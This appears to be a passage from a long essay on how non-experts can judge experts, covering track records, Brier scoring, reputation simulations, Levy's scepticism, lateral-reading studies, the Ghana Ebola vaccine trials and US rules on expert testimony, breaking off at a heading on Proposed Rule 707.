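A correct answer is stronger evidence of expertise when it is harder to guess. Suppose a layperson thinks someone is equally likely to be an expert, who answers correctly 90% of the time, or a guesser. If the person answers a yes/no question correctly, the likelihood ratio (an expert's chance of being right divided by a guesser's) is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and the chance that the person is an expert rises from 50% to 64%. If the question had 100 equally likely answers, the ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90, and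 the chance would rise to 99%.

Real guessers do better than this because they can pick the most common answer. Someone with no medical training who recommends paracetamol for every headache will often be right. So the relevant number is how many answers a sensible non-expert would have found plausible, which can be much smaller than the number of drugs in the pharmacy.

### Lucky streaks

A long run of correct yes/no answers can also be convincing. The chance of guessing ten in a row is ½ multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024. But if 1,000 people are guessing, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is:

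1 − (1,023 ÷ 1,024)^1,000 ≈ 62%

A newspaper that searches many forecasters for a perfect record after the event will often find one even if nobody has any skill. Suppose that 1,000 forecasters each make ten yes-or-no predictions, and that one is always right while the other 999 guess at random. On average, about one of the guessers will also get all ten right, so a forecaster with a perfect record has about a 51% chance of being the real expert. If the same person gets the next ten right, the chance rises to 99.9%. A layperson should ask how many people were making predictions, and give most weight to the predictions a forecaster made after attracting attention.

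Many people do not discount luck in this way. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, asked 378 students in Thailand and Singapore to bet on five coin flips. The students supplied the coins, and a different volunteer flipped each time. Each student had five numbered envelopes, each containing a prediction for one flip. Before betting on a flip, they could pay to open its envelope. Those who did not pay opened it for free after the flip.

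The researchers distributed the predictions so that about half the students who had seen only correct predictions would see another correct one at the next flip. After the fourth flip, 23 students had seen four correct predictions, but only in their own envelopes. The stage magician Derren Brown had used this method on British television in 2008 to appear to predict six winning horses in a row for one person.

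Powdthavee and Riyanto set aside the 55 students who paid for the first prediction, before they had seen any track record. Among the rest, about 9% of those whose first prediction was correct paid for the second, and 43% of those whose first four were correct paid for the fifth. The 43% is imprecise because it comes from at most 23 people, but no more than about 4% of students with mixed results paid in any round. The share also rose to 17% after four wrong predictions in a row, perhaps because some students hoped to bet the opposite way.

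### Scoring every forecast

A single spectacular success can mislead people even more. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, they reason that forecasters who overreact to what they see are more likely to make extreme predictions, and so are more likely to have predicted an extreme event when one happens.

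Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey to correctly predict a rise in inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

The remedy is to score all of someone's forecasts, including the dull ones. A common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. For a forecaster who gave an 80% chance of rain on a day when it rained:

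Brier score = (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

On a dry day, the same forecast would score 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The method works for anyone who gives probabilities, and for AI systems answering test questions.

Suppose a financial crash happens in one year out of 20. A pessimist who gives a 90% chance of a crash every year will seem to have foreseen it, but his average score over the 20 years is 0.77. A colleague who says 5% every year gives no warning of the crash and scores about 0.05. But her score does not show that she knows much about markets, because anyone who knew how rare crashes are could have made the same forecasts. A forecaster has to beat her score to show more skill than that.

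Scores are also hard to compare when experts have answered different questions. As Huang points out in *Track Records*, a top scientist who is interested only in extremely difficult problems may have a worse record than a less able colleague. An expert could exploit this by making public predictions only when they are easy. Fan (2026), in *Regulating Strategic Track-Record Building*, uses mathematical models to argue that track records help novices, but that experts can build them strategically to influence a novice who knows the whole record. Fan concludes that only institutional rules can prevent this. One such rule would be to require everyone in a forecasting tournament to answer the same questions.

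### Verified experts who vouch for others

Laypeople can check the track records of only a few experts themselves, but Goldman argued that those few can help them judge many more. An expert with a proven record probably passes on some of her information and methods to the people she trains. She can also say which colleagues are competent, including some she did not train.

This would stop the regress that troubled Hardwig and Brewer, in which a layperson always needs another expert to vouch for the last one. Suppose the councillors asked a professor to rank Ames's and Boyd's degrees. She had inspected the county's bridges for 20 years and had repeatedly named the ones that later needed emergency repairs, which the councillors could check in the county's accounts. They would still depend on her for the ranking, but they would no longer need another expert to vouch for her.

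The professor's record is better evidence of how well she judges bridges than of how well she judges engineers. Goldman conceded that some experts teach their skills less well than others or certify trainees by looser standards, and he advised novices to find out about training programmes. Each further step from the expert whose record the layperson checked adds another chance of error.

### A simulated community that learns whom to ask

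Goldman's proposal requires someone to identify the first few experts. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, used a computer simulation to test whether a group could do this when nobody starts with a reputation. Their data came from an earlier study in which 376 Americans judged how likely 1,200 general-knowledge claims were to be true. One of the claims was that the first handheld calculator was built before 1975. Half the claims were true.

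Each participant became an agent in the simulation, which gave the participant's own answers whenever another agent consulted it. Every agent had an urn that at first contained one ball for each member of the group, including itself. In each of 1,000 rounds, every agent went through these steps:

1. It picked one of the 1,200 claims at random.
2. It drew a ball from its urn and consulted the agent named on it.
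3. The simulation revealed whether the claim was true and gave both agents' answers a Brier score.
4. If the other agent had the better score, it put an extra ball with that agent's name into its urn. Otherwise it added a ball with its own name.

An agent whose answers often beat other agents' therefore gained more balls, which made others more likely to consult it. A second version of the simulation pooled all the urns at the start of each round, and every agent drew from the pool. This gave each agent a shared reputation, so others could learn about it without having consulted it.

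In both versions, the group found its better-informed agents. In a typical run with private urns, the correlation between how often others consulted an agent and the share of claims it judged correctly rose to about 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation with its average Brier score reached −0.53, which is negative because lower scores are better. Douven and Kriegeskorte then ran each version 1,000 times. Sharing reputations helped the group find its best members faster. The difference in correlations was small, but it was statistically significant in almost every round and usually very large compared with the variation between runs.

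The agents also scored better than they would have by relying on themselves. This advantage was greatest early on and then shrank, which Douven and Kriegeskorte attribute to luck. An agent that beats another on one claim by chance gains a ball and keeps it even if its later answers are worse. Douven and Kriegeskorte suggest letting agents remove the balls of anyone who repeatedly does worse than them.

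We can infer little from this advantage about what a layperson would gain, because the simulation credited each agent with the better of the two answers after revealing the truth. A real person has to decide whether to defer before knowing who is right. The correlations do not have this problem, because they relate how often others consulted an agent to its performance on all 1,200 claims.

Douven and Kriegeskorte emphasise that their agents never reason about track records or trust anyone blindly. But an urn is in effect a track record, since it holds more balls with an agent's name the more often that agent has done better. The agents can build these records only because they are given the true answer in every round, for 1,000 rounds. A patient may see the results of only a few operations in her life. The model also leaves out the cost of consulting someone and any arguments the agents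 might give for their answers.

### Public records that mislead a community

Huang's own simulation is much less encouraging, even though everyone in it can see everyone else's complete, correctly scored record. Her simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, they toss the coin once and revise their estimates, some more accurately than others. They also shift their estimates, to varying degrees, towards the average estimate of the colleagues who have best predicted the tosses so far.

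Huang compared scientists who listened to their most successful colleagues with scientists who ranked one another in the same way but formed their beliefs only from their own tosses. On average over 600 runs, those who listened to colleagues ended up with less accurate beliefs. A scientist's standing in their group was also a much worse guide to her accuracy.

After a few coin tosses, some scientists have good records by chance, and their mistakes spread as others defer to them. Everyone's opinions then become so similar that later results barely show whose are more accurate. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, for instance, even a long series of predictions will hardly distinguish someone who believes the chance is 70% from someone who believes it is 72%.

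Having the scientists ignore one another for the first 50 tosses helped most. By the time they used one another's track records, the records had become informative, and listening greatly improved accuracy. Having half the scientists choose at random whom to listen to helped less, because they sometimes listened to colleagues with poor records.

Douven and Kriegeskorte's agents could not go wrong in this way, because they never changed their answers after consulting someone, so one agent's mistake could not spread to another. Real scientists do influence one another. Together, the two simulations suggest that laypeople should trust a community's judgement of its own members more if those members built up long records before they started to follow one another. This weakens the case for relying on experts who vouch for others, at least in a young field where a few people had early successes.

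### When there is no usable record

Many experts never get a clear result to score, sometimes because people act on a warning and so remove the evidence that it was right. If the council follows Boyd's advice and bans lorries from the bridge, it will not find out whether the bridge would have failed under them. Nobody could test Edmunds's estimate of half a million deaths either, because the government imposed restrictions to keep the virus from spreading that far.

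*Psychological Insights for Judging Expertise* (2025) distinguishes "show-it" from "know-it" performances by how visible, measurable and immediate they are. The distinction is meant to help people recognise when to take more care in judging an expert. For example, a listener can hear a violinist play a wrong note, but a juror cannot see whether a forensic examiner has matched two fingerprints correctly. Even a conviction does not confirm the match, because the jury may have relied on it.

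Other results arrive too late. Voters have to decide on climate policy long before they can see whether a forecast for 2100 is right. They can look at how well forecasts from the 1990s have done, but this helps only if today's forecasters use similar methods.

Using a track record means assuming that the future will resemble the past in the relevant way. Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, treats testing an informant's reliability as an inductive inference, a generalisation from observed cases. An epidemiologist who had forecast 20 influenza seasons well might have been less reliable in 2020, when the virus was new and people were changing their behaviour in response to it. How much her earlier success should count depends on how far Covid-19 resembles influenza, which was part of what Edmunds and Gupta disagreed about.

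Even with quick results and stable conditions, there may be too few comparable cases to judge an expert by. Suppose two surgeons are equally good and 90% of their patients survive. After 20 operations each, there is about a 42% chance that one will have lost at least two more patients than the other. When failures are rare, an expert can also be right almost every time without being able to predict them. If one bridge in 1,000 fails each year, an engineer who declares every bridge safe for the coming year will be right 99.9% of the time. To judge Ames's record, the councillors would need to know what he had said about the few bridges that did fail.

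Finally, a record may exist but be out of a layperson's reach. Huang notes that only a fraction of what scientists believe gets into print, and Goldman observed that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often the witnesses have been right. Lawyers and judges do look up expert witnesses' histories, but Cheng explains in *Expert Histories* (2025) that these concern whether earlier courts admitted or excluded the expert's testimony. Those rulings depend on the facts of each case and record what judges thought of the testimony, so a witness can have an unblemished history without anyone having checked whether her answers were correct.

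## Whether non-experts can use these criteria well

Levy thinks Goldman and Anderson chose the right criteria, because reliable experts do tend to have better credentials, more support from colleagues and better records than unreliable ones. But he argues that a novice can't use the criteria to find out whom to trust, because applying them to a serious dispute would take much of the expertise they were supposed to replace.

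### Levy's argument

Levy holds that the criteria can only extend trust that someone already has. Someone who trusts universities has a reason to trust a professor when she learns where he works, but his job is not itself a reason to trust universities. Levy adds that the average Fox News viewer and the average *New York Times* reader do not look up the experts they come across. Both rely on a caption or introduction that gives the expert's position, which is rational because they trust their source to choose experts well. If the viewer ends up with worse beliefs about the climate, it is not because he skipped a check that the reader made.

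The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A novice who does not know whom to trust needs criteria that pick out the more reliable expert without requiring her to judge the dispute itself.
2. In disputes that persist, both sides can usually point to credentials, supporters, past successes and the other side's interests.
3. She therefore has to decide which side's signs are genuine, for example by judging whether a consensus formed in a sound way.
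4. Such judgements take expertise, either in the field or in how fields relate to one another.
5. Experts who settle questions outside their own field are usually unreliable, and novices are unlikely to do better.
6. So a novice who settles a persistent dispute with the criteria is also unreliable, and if she realises this, she has a reason to doubt her conclusion.

Philosophers call the practice in step 5 epistemic trespassing. Levy argues that novices who apply Goldman's criteria commit a version of it.

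Levy's examples mostly support steps 2 and 3. Frederick Seitz, who helped climate sceptics, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences, so a layperson checking credentials would have found excellent ones on both sides. Track records can be just as hard to use. If new brake pads work well, the driver knows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Experts also disagree about some records. One study estimated that the 2008 recession caused more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD countries, while other research found that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. Levy suggests that a novice has little hope of scoring researchers' predictions when the researchers cannot agree how many people died.

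### Where the argument is too strong

The argument covers only disputes that have lasted. Levy writes that when anyone can read an expert's record, disputes tend not to persist, because people have already used the record to settle them. The argument therefore tends to leave out cases where the criteria worked. For example, a patient who checks the register and rejects an unlicensed surgeon has used a criterion well, but no controversy results. Levy accepts that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony, so his pessimism is about the cases that remain.

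Step 4 also requires more than a novice needs. Judging whether a funder has influenced a field takes some knowledge, but not necessarily an expert's. Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out. The novice does not need certainty either, since even a weak sign may be enough when she has to act. Levy could reply that the novice cannot know whether the sign is reliable. Researchers have studied some signs, such as industry funding, but to use their figures she has to extend trust again, this time to the researchers.

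The comparison with trespassing is the weakest step in Levy's argument. Levy defines a trespasser as an expert who judges a question in another field by assessing the evidence himself. Thabo Mbeki, though not an expert, did much the same when he read papers on AZT and decided it was dangerous. A citizen who asks whether HIV researchers still take Peter Duesberg seriously is asking about the researchers, not about HIV. Levy would say that answering this also takes knowledge of how the field works. Perhaps it does, but physicists' errors about biology are poor evidence of how often citizens get such questions wrong, and finding that out requires testing citizens.

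The claim that trust can only spread from existing trust is easier to defend. Goldman's answer to it was to start from results anyone can see, such as an eclipse or a repaired car. Someone who distrusts every official body can still notice that the weather forecast is usually right, and may come to trust meteorologists. But when the same meteorologists talk about the climate in 2100, that person has to decide whether success at forecasting the weather shows competence at predicting the climate, and climate sceptics deny that it does.

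### An expert can lack authority on a question

Even a novice who correctly identifies an expert may not know whether to believe her. The philosopher Arnon Keren argues in *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) that these are different problems. A person can be an expert in a whole field, but she has authority, in his sense, only on the particular questions where her belief is well founded. A good cardiologist who gives a hasty opinion about a rare heart condition is still an expert on hearts, but lacks authority about that condition.

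In 1877, for example, the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli observed straight lines on the surface of Mars. They were an optical illusion, but *Misplaced trust in expertise* points out that his claim was reasonable by the standards of the time, and other astronomers judged it so. Percival Lowell used the same observations to argue that intelligent aliens had dug irrigation ditches, an inference that trained astronomers recognised as unwarranted. A newspaper reader could have established that both men knew a lot about Mars. To learn that Lowell had no authority on the ditches, the reader would have had to find out what other astronomers thought of that particular claim.

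Most criteria for judging experts are about the person, not the particular claim. A doctorate, a long career and a good record all suggest that someone is usually right about a field, so a layperson who relies on them has to assume that the present question is a typical one. Agreement among colleagues can be about a single claim, which may be a reason to rank it above credentials, even though it is harder to interpret.

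*Misplaced trust in expertise* calls people like Lowell rogue experts and says they may be more dangerous than fake experts. Fake experts have no relevant training, so a look at their CVs exposes them. One example is Del Bigtree, a television producer who campaigns against vaccines. The same check would not expose a rogue expert such as Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize in medicine and later spread false claims about Covid-19 vaccines.

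The paper also disputes the idea that misconceptions spread because people no longer trust experts. It cites surveys in which 76% of American adults had confidence in scientists at the start of 2016 and 77% in 2021. In the European Union, only 6% had an unfavourable view of university scientists. These figures fit the paper's alternative explanation, that many people trust experts but choose the wrong ones. They do not prove it, because someone who tells a pollster he trusts scientists may still ignore all scientists on vaccines.

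Keren raises a second difficulty for people who use evidence to find an authority. He assumes something like the strict deference that Grundmann describes, in which a layperson sets aside her own reasons about the question. If she checks whether the expert's answer sounds plausible before deferring, she is still relying on those reasons. She can avoid this by looking only at evidence about the expert, but many people seem to judge the expert by how plausible the answer sounds.

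### Judging scientists by their conclusions

In 2011 Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman published an experiment with about 1,500 American adults. They showed participants a fictional scientist with a doctorate, a post at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences, along with an extract from his book. Depending on the version, he said either that climate change was an established danger or that the evidence was unsettled. They then asked participants whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

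His credentials were the same in both versions, but participants' answers depended heavily on whether his view suited their values. When he described climate change as a danger, people with individualist values were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarians to call him an expert. When he said the evidence was unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to call him one. The researchers found similar patterns for nuclear waste and for laws on carrying concealed handguns.

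This looks like plain bias, but some of it could come from sensible reasoning. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that climate change is dangerous. She meets a scientist and thinks it equally likely that he is reliable (right 90% of the time) or no better than a coin toss. If he says that climate change is not dangerous:

- A reliable scientist would say this with probability (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18.
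- An unreliable one would say it with probability 0.5.
- The chance that he is reliable is therefore 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.5), or about 26%.

If he had agreed with her, the chance would have been about 62%. A man who is 90% sure of the opposite would get the same two figures the other way round. Both men did the arithmetic correctly, but they now disagree about who is an expert as well as about the climate. If one of them started with a badly founded opinion, he will change his mind less than he should in response to the scientist.

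The philosopher Johnny Brennan (2020) criticises Anderson's procedure with this sort of novice in mind. He argues that people who already hold wrong opinions need her criteria most but are the least likely to use them correctly, because they lack the knowledge to apply them and tend to resist correction. He proposes that novices assess themselves as they would assess an expert, though he is only guardedly optimistic that this would work.

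Levy doubts that novices know enough even for that. Brennan gives the example of William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are warming the planet. Brennan considers Happer a trespasser but admits that a novice might not realise it. Levy replies that this is even harder to recognise than Brennan suggests, because climate science needs physicists, so Happer's training does not prove that he is outside his field.

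But people can check some of their own judgments without knowing the field. A participant in Kahan's experiment could have asked herself whether she would have called the same man an expert if he had said the opposite. If not, she was judging his conclusion rather than his credentials. She may still have good reasons for her opinion about the climate, but she should not count her low view of him as another.

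Anderson can accept nearly all of this, because the tendency Kahan studied is among the social conditions she blames for citizens' mistakes. Levy thinks citizens are mostly willing to use the criteria but lack the necessary expertise. If people have no stake in the answer to a task, Anderson's account implies that they should do well, while Levy's implies that they should struggle whenever the signs are hard to interpret.

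### What people do without a stake in the answer

Blogs show what people say about experts when no researcher has set them a task. After *Knowing with Experts*, Kutrovátz collected blog discussions of the vaccine against H1N1, the influenza strain that caused the 2009 pandemic. In *Expert authority and ad verecundiam arguments* (2012), he compared the appeals to authority in these discussions with two theories. Logic textbooks tend to class such appeals as fallacies, whereas social epistemologists regard them as a normal part of learning from others. He also compared the bloggers' reasoning with the criteria philosophers recommend, in what he called a rough case study.

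Blog discussions can show which reasons people think are worth giving in public, but they are much weaker evidence of how people choose whom to trust. Someone who has decided against a vaccine can look up the manufacturer's profits afterwards, and her comment will read the same as if the profits had persuaded her. The discussions also don't show whether people who cited better criteria trusted better experts, because testing that requires a task with a known answer.

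Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, described 27 prominent findings to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology and asked them whether other researchers had reproduced each one. Participants were right 59% of the time, or 67% when the researchers also told them how strong the original study's evidence was.

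Most of the 59% accuracy probably has little to do with judging experts, because the participants were judging how plausible a finding sounded, and everybody has some experience of how people behave. They would have had less experience to draw on if the findings had been about proteins. The rise to 67% is more relevant, because laypeople who could not have calculated the strength of the evidence made better predictions once somebody calculated it and explained the result. If they were equally good at spotting successes and failures, their likelihood ratio rose from about 1.4 to 2.

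### Fact-checkers, historians and students

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, came closer to testing the criteria themselves. They watched 45 people think aloud while judging live websites: ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates, and 25 first-year Stanford students. All could leave a site and search the internet.

The first task was to compare articles about bullying from two medical bodies with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's main journal. The American College of Pediatricians has 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its article advised schools against anti-bullying programmes that focus on particular groups of pupils. The second task concerned an article against raising the minimum wage, on the site of a self-described non-profit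 research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had in fact created the institute.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average score for judging the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average score for judging the minimum wage site (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
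| Share who traced the minimum wage site to the firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Every fact-checker rated the Academy more reliable than the College, half the historians could not choose between them, and 60% of the students preferred the College. So many students are unlikely to have chosen the College because they shared its views on sexuality. They praised its abstract, references, layout and lack of advertisements, and one took the ".org" in its address as a sign of government support. Anderson's account does not explain their mistake well, because they seem to have had no motive for making it.

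The historians' mistake is more instructive, because they judge sources for a living. Seven of the ten commented on the College's references, and several trusted the article more because it cited medical journals. Citing good journals is a sign of scholarship, but anyone can copy a list of references. Heuer and Glassman (2024), in *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, drew up 11 criteria from watching journalists and members of a German state parliament judge news sites. They considered only six of these hard to manipulate, including a site's reputation, its authors and the sources it uses. The six did not include a site's design or its description of itself.

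The fact-checkers barely read the articles at first. They left the College's opening page after an average of 32 seconds to look for what others had written about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The historians who left the page at all took an average of 88 seconds. One checker stayed eight seconds, searched for the College's name and learned from Wikipedia why it had split from the Academy. When he returned to the article, he noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out" and realised what it probably referred to. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

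This result partly supports Levy. The checkers depended on trust, since they used Wikipedia, newspapers and public radio to judge a site they had never seen. Someone who distrusted all of these could have followed the same steps and learned nothing. But the result counts against Levy's claim that for the most part people already use the criteria as well as anyone can expect. The historians and students could open the same newspapers and presumably trusted many of them, yet they did far worse, mostly because they did not look or did not know how to search. One historian who wanted to know who was behind the wage site typed its name into a search engine without quotation marks and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating.

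The groups were small, and the tasks were easier than the disputes that worry Levy. Good reporters had already exposed the lobbying firm posing as a research institute, and the checkers did not have to choose between two groups of qualified scientists.

### The suspended Ebola vaccine trials

The public in Ghana did have to make such a choice. During the West African Ebola outbreak that began in 2014, the country's Food and Drugs Authority approved trials of two vaccines, made by Janssen and GlaxoSmithKline, in the town of Hohoe. Ghana had recorded no cases. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, said the GlaxoSmithKline trial was unsafe. It objected to including children and doubted that the country was ready.

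Newspapers accused the regulator of going ahead without telling the public. A rumour spread that the trials were meant to bring Ebola into the country, and some people recalled earlier research misconduct in Africa. Parliament suspended the trials and let them proceed five months later, but by then they had lost momentum, and they never took place.

Anderson's criteria would have been little help to a Ghanaian citizen. She ranks individual scientists, but the regulator and the Academy both spoke as institutions, so outsiders could not tell whose expertise lay behind a statement. The regulator was responsible for clinical trials, which is some reason to prefer its judgement. But that responsibility does not show that it had checked this trial well, and the Academy also had members who knew about trials. There was also no settled consensus to look up. Anderson assumes a high school education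 and access to the Web, but many people in the rural areas where such trials often take place had neither, and got their news from the radio, neighbours and traditional leaders.

One proposed remedy is for experts to do more of the work of assessment, since it is easier for them. Along with their conclusions, they would give their qualifications, their record, any conflicts of interest and how far other scientists agree. They would also say where people can check each of these. In Ghana, the scientists on each side would have given their names, and those running the trials would have answered questions at public meetings. Because dishonest experts could supply false information, science journalists would check it first. This works only if people can trust the journalists, and Ghana's newspapers had helped cause the alarm.

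Hoogeveen's experiment somewhat supports the idea, since participants did better once they had a summary of the evidence. But the remedy suits disputes like Ghana's, where laypeople lack the information that the criteria require. In the disputes Levy describes, laypeople have plenty of information from both sides but cannot tell which of it to believe. Seeing Seitz's CV, for example, would not have helped them judge him, because his credentials were excellent.

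Levy would rather change the information people encounter than how they judge it. He notes that when towns grew too large for buyers to know the sellers, trade associations and government rules partly replaced personal reputation. He wants similar arrangements to give reliable news sources a wider reach and make real experts easier to find than charlatans. He concedes that this could give too much power to governments and companies that might abuse it.

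### Teaching people to check sources

Levy also doubts that teaching people to use the criteria would help many of them. The best evidence against him comes from schools. Edutopia, an education website, describes a trial in which half of the high school students had six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading, while the rest took their usual government classes. After three months the researchers tested how well both groups could judge websites and the claims on them. Scores rose by 71% among students who had the lessons and by 25% among the rest. These gains are relative to each group's starting score, so they do not show how many students ended up judging websites well.

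Shorter training can help too. Heuer and Glassman report that tips published by Facebook, such as looking closely at a site's address and checking other reports, made people in the United States and India better at telling true news from false. The American participants were still better several weeks later. A study of more than 33,000 people in 16 countries found that the tips, combined with reminders to think about accuracy, improved the truthfulness of the news people were willing to share.

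However, the Cologne students who watched a video about the easiness effect still trusted easy explanations as much as before. This may be because the video warned them about a bias, whereas the lessons and tips gave people something to do, such as opening a new tab, although the studies also measured different things.

All this training covered websites and news, whereas Kutrovátz wanted schools to teach how science works. Lateral reading might have led Mbeki to the 1994 investigation in *Science*, but it would also have led him to Duesberg. A fair test of Kutrovátz's proposal would give pupils a dispute like the one over AZT, with real scientists on both sides, and see whether those who had learned how science works were better at telling which side other specialists believed.

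## Meta-expert judgement in courts, newsrooms, funding panels and peer review

Some people have to judge experts as part of their job. In *Knowing with Experts*, Kutrovátz pointed out that the people who regulate, fund or report on science are usually laypeople in the fields they deal with. If, as he assumed, people get better at judging experts with practice, judges and journalists should be better at it than most citizens. But practice helps little unless people find out which of their judgements were right, and in these jobs they often don't.

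### The tests American judges use

When a party in an American trial calls an expert witness, the judge decides whether the jury may hear her, and the jurors then decide how much to believe her. *Laudan’s Meta-Rule for Evaluating Evidence and the Case of Expert Testimony* (Saccardi, 2025) traces how the judge's test has changed. The test began with *Frye v. United States* in 1923, when a court refused to admit the results of an early blood-pressure lie detector because scientists in the relevant field had not generally accepted the technique.

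A judge who applies Frye mainly needs contextual knowledge. She has to find out what specialists think of a technique, but not whether they are right. Saccardi objects that a field can come to agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and that agreement often forms too slowly for a trial. It can also be hard to say which field is relevant. If only fingerprint examiners count, fingerprint comparison will pass easily.

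The 1975 Federal Rules of Evidence left *Frye*'s status unclear because Rule 702 allowed qualified experts to testify but did not mention general acceptance. The Supreme Court settled the question in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Court made judges gatekeepers who must check that scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that judges should look at an expert's method, not her conclusion, and listed five factors they might consider, including general acceptance.

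| Daubert factor | What the judge has to find out | Knowledge mainly needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Could a test show that the theory or technique is wrong, and has anyone run one? | Substantial |
| Peer review | Have other scientists reviewed the work, and has a journal published it? | Contextual |
| Error rate | How often does the technique give a wrong answer? | Contextual if someone has measured the rate in similar cases, otherwise substantial |
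| Standards | Do standards exist for using the technique, and does anyone maintain them? | Contextual |
| General acceptance | Do specialists widely accept it? | Contextual |

Two later cases widened the judge's task. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court allowed judges to exclude testimony if the "analytical gap" between an expert's data and her conclusion was too large. A judge can hardly assess that gap without considering the conclusion, though in *Daubert* the Court had told judges not to evaluate conclusions. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended gatekeeping from scientists to all experts. A 2000 amendment to Rule 702 incorporated all three decisions.

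Under the current rule, the party calling a qualified expert must show that her testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party must show each of these to be more likely than not. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, explains that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury. A judge who doubts that a method works can therefore no longer admit the testimony and let the jurors decide whether the method is reliable.

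The text of Rule 702 does not list the Daubert factors. The rule requires the judge to decide whether a method is reliable, which is a question about the expert's subject, but most of the factors give her contextual evidence for an answer.

### What judges and jurors understand

For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges to test whether they understood the factors, asking how they would apply falsifiability, error rates, peer review and general acceptance. Falsifiability, part of the testing factor, means that evidence could show a claim to be false. The judges overwhelmingly supported gatekeeping, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates. Roughly seven in ten understood peer review and eight in ten general acceptance.

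The judges thus did far better on the two clearly contextual factors. Their trouble with error rates matters more than their trouble with falsifiability, because an error rate amounts to a technique's track record, which ought to be one of the best signs a layperson has. But people need to know some statistics to use it. The survey is 25 years old and probably understates what judges can do in a real case, where lawyers on both sides explain the concepts to them in writing.

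In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed mock jurors a videotaped trial about whether exposure to industrial chemicals had made a man ill. They varied how complicated an expert's testimony was and how impressive his credentials were. Better credentials made the expert more persuasive when his testimony was complicated, but made little difference when it was simple.

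This is roughly what Kutrovátz would recommend, since the jurors turned to contextual knowledge when they could no longer follow the substance. But it also gives lawyers a reason to hire an eminent witness and let him testify in terms jurors can't follow. And because the researchers assigned the credentials, the experiment can't show whether jurors who relied on credentials would reach more accurate verdicts.

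### Whether judges have any usable criteria

Saccardi argues that they do not, at least at present. He imagines a Judge Smith who knows nothing about forensic medicine and admits the testimony of a Dr Johnson because Johnson's methods seem sound. They are sound, but a Dr Franklin, who only argues for the side that pays him, could have seemed just as convincing. If so, Smith was right about Johnson by luck.

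This argument is against a proposal by the philosopher Larry Laudan, who thought jurors should see all the reliable and relevant evidence and nothing else. A court can't follow that rule for expert testimony until it can tell which experts are reliable. Laudan suggested that judges could let the jury assess reliability, but Saccardi replies that jurors are laypeople too, so this only postpones the problem.

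He also considers the signs of expertise that philosophers recommend, and finds that some of the best are unreliable in trials. Each side hires its own experts, so a financial interest does not distinguish one witness from another, and lawyers pick witnesses who are good at handling objections. Guerrero has suggested a public database that would list licensed experts' qualifications, their standing among colleagues and evidence of their integrity. He admits it is unclear how anyone could rate the experts' work without asking other experts.

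Saccardi is convincing about the substantial factors, and the survey of judges supports him. But he goes too far in saying that the Daubert standard completely ignores how laypeople can recognise trustworthy experts. Judge Smith could ask whether other forensic physicians use Dr Johnson's method, whether anyone has published tests of it, and how often it fails. Dr Franklin would find those questions harder to answer than questions about his reasoning, because the answers depend on people he does not control.

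Some scholars want judges to rely almost entirely on such questions. David Caudill, Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in a 2024 law review article that judges should find out what the scientific consensus is and not evaluate expertise themselves. That would bring courts close to Frye again, with the same difficulty of deciding which field to ask. Jennifer Mnookin, whom Saccardi cites, found that courts often fail to apply Daubert rigorously to traditional forensic sciences, so the difficulty is a practical one. Practitioners of those sciences accept their own methods, so a judge would also need to ask scientists who do not earn a living from them.

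Judges do not always admit eminent experts, however. Saccardi mentions antitrust cases in which judges excluded Nobel Prize-winning economists. Such rulings may be sensible, because a prize for economic theory does not show that a particular model fits a particular market. But judges seldom learn whether they were right. If a higher court reviews the ruling, it considers whether the judge applied the law properly, and nobody later checks the expert's answer.

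### Proposed Rule 707

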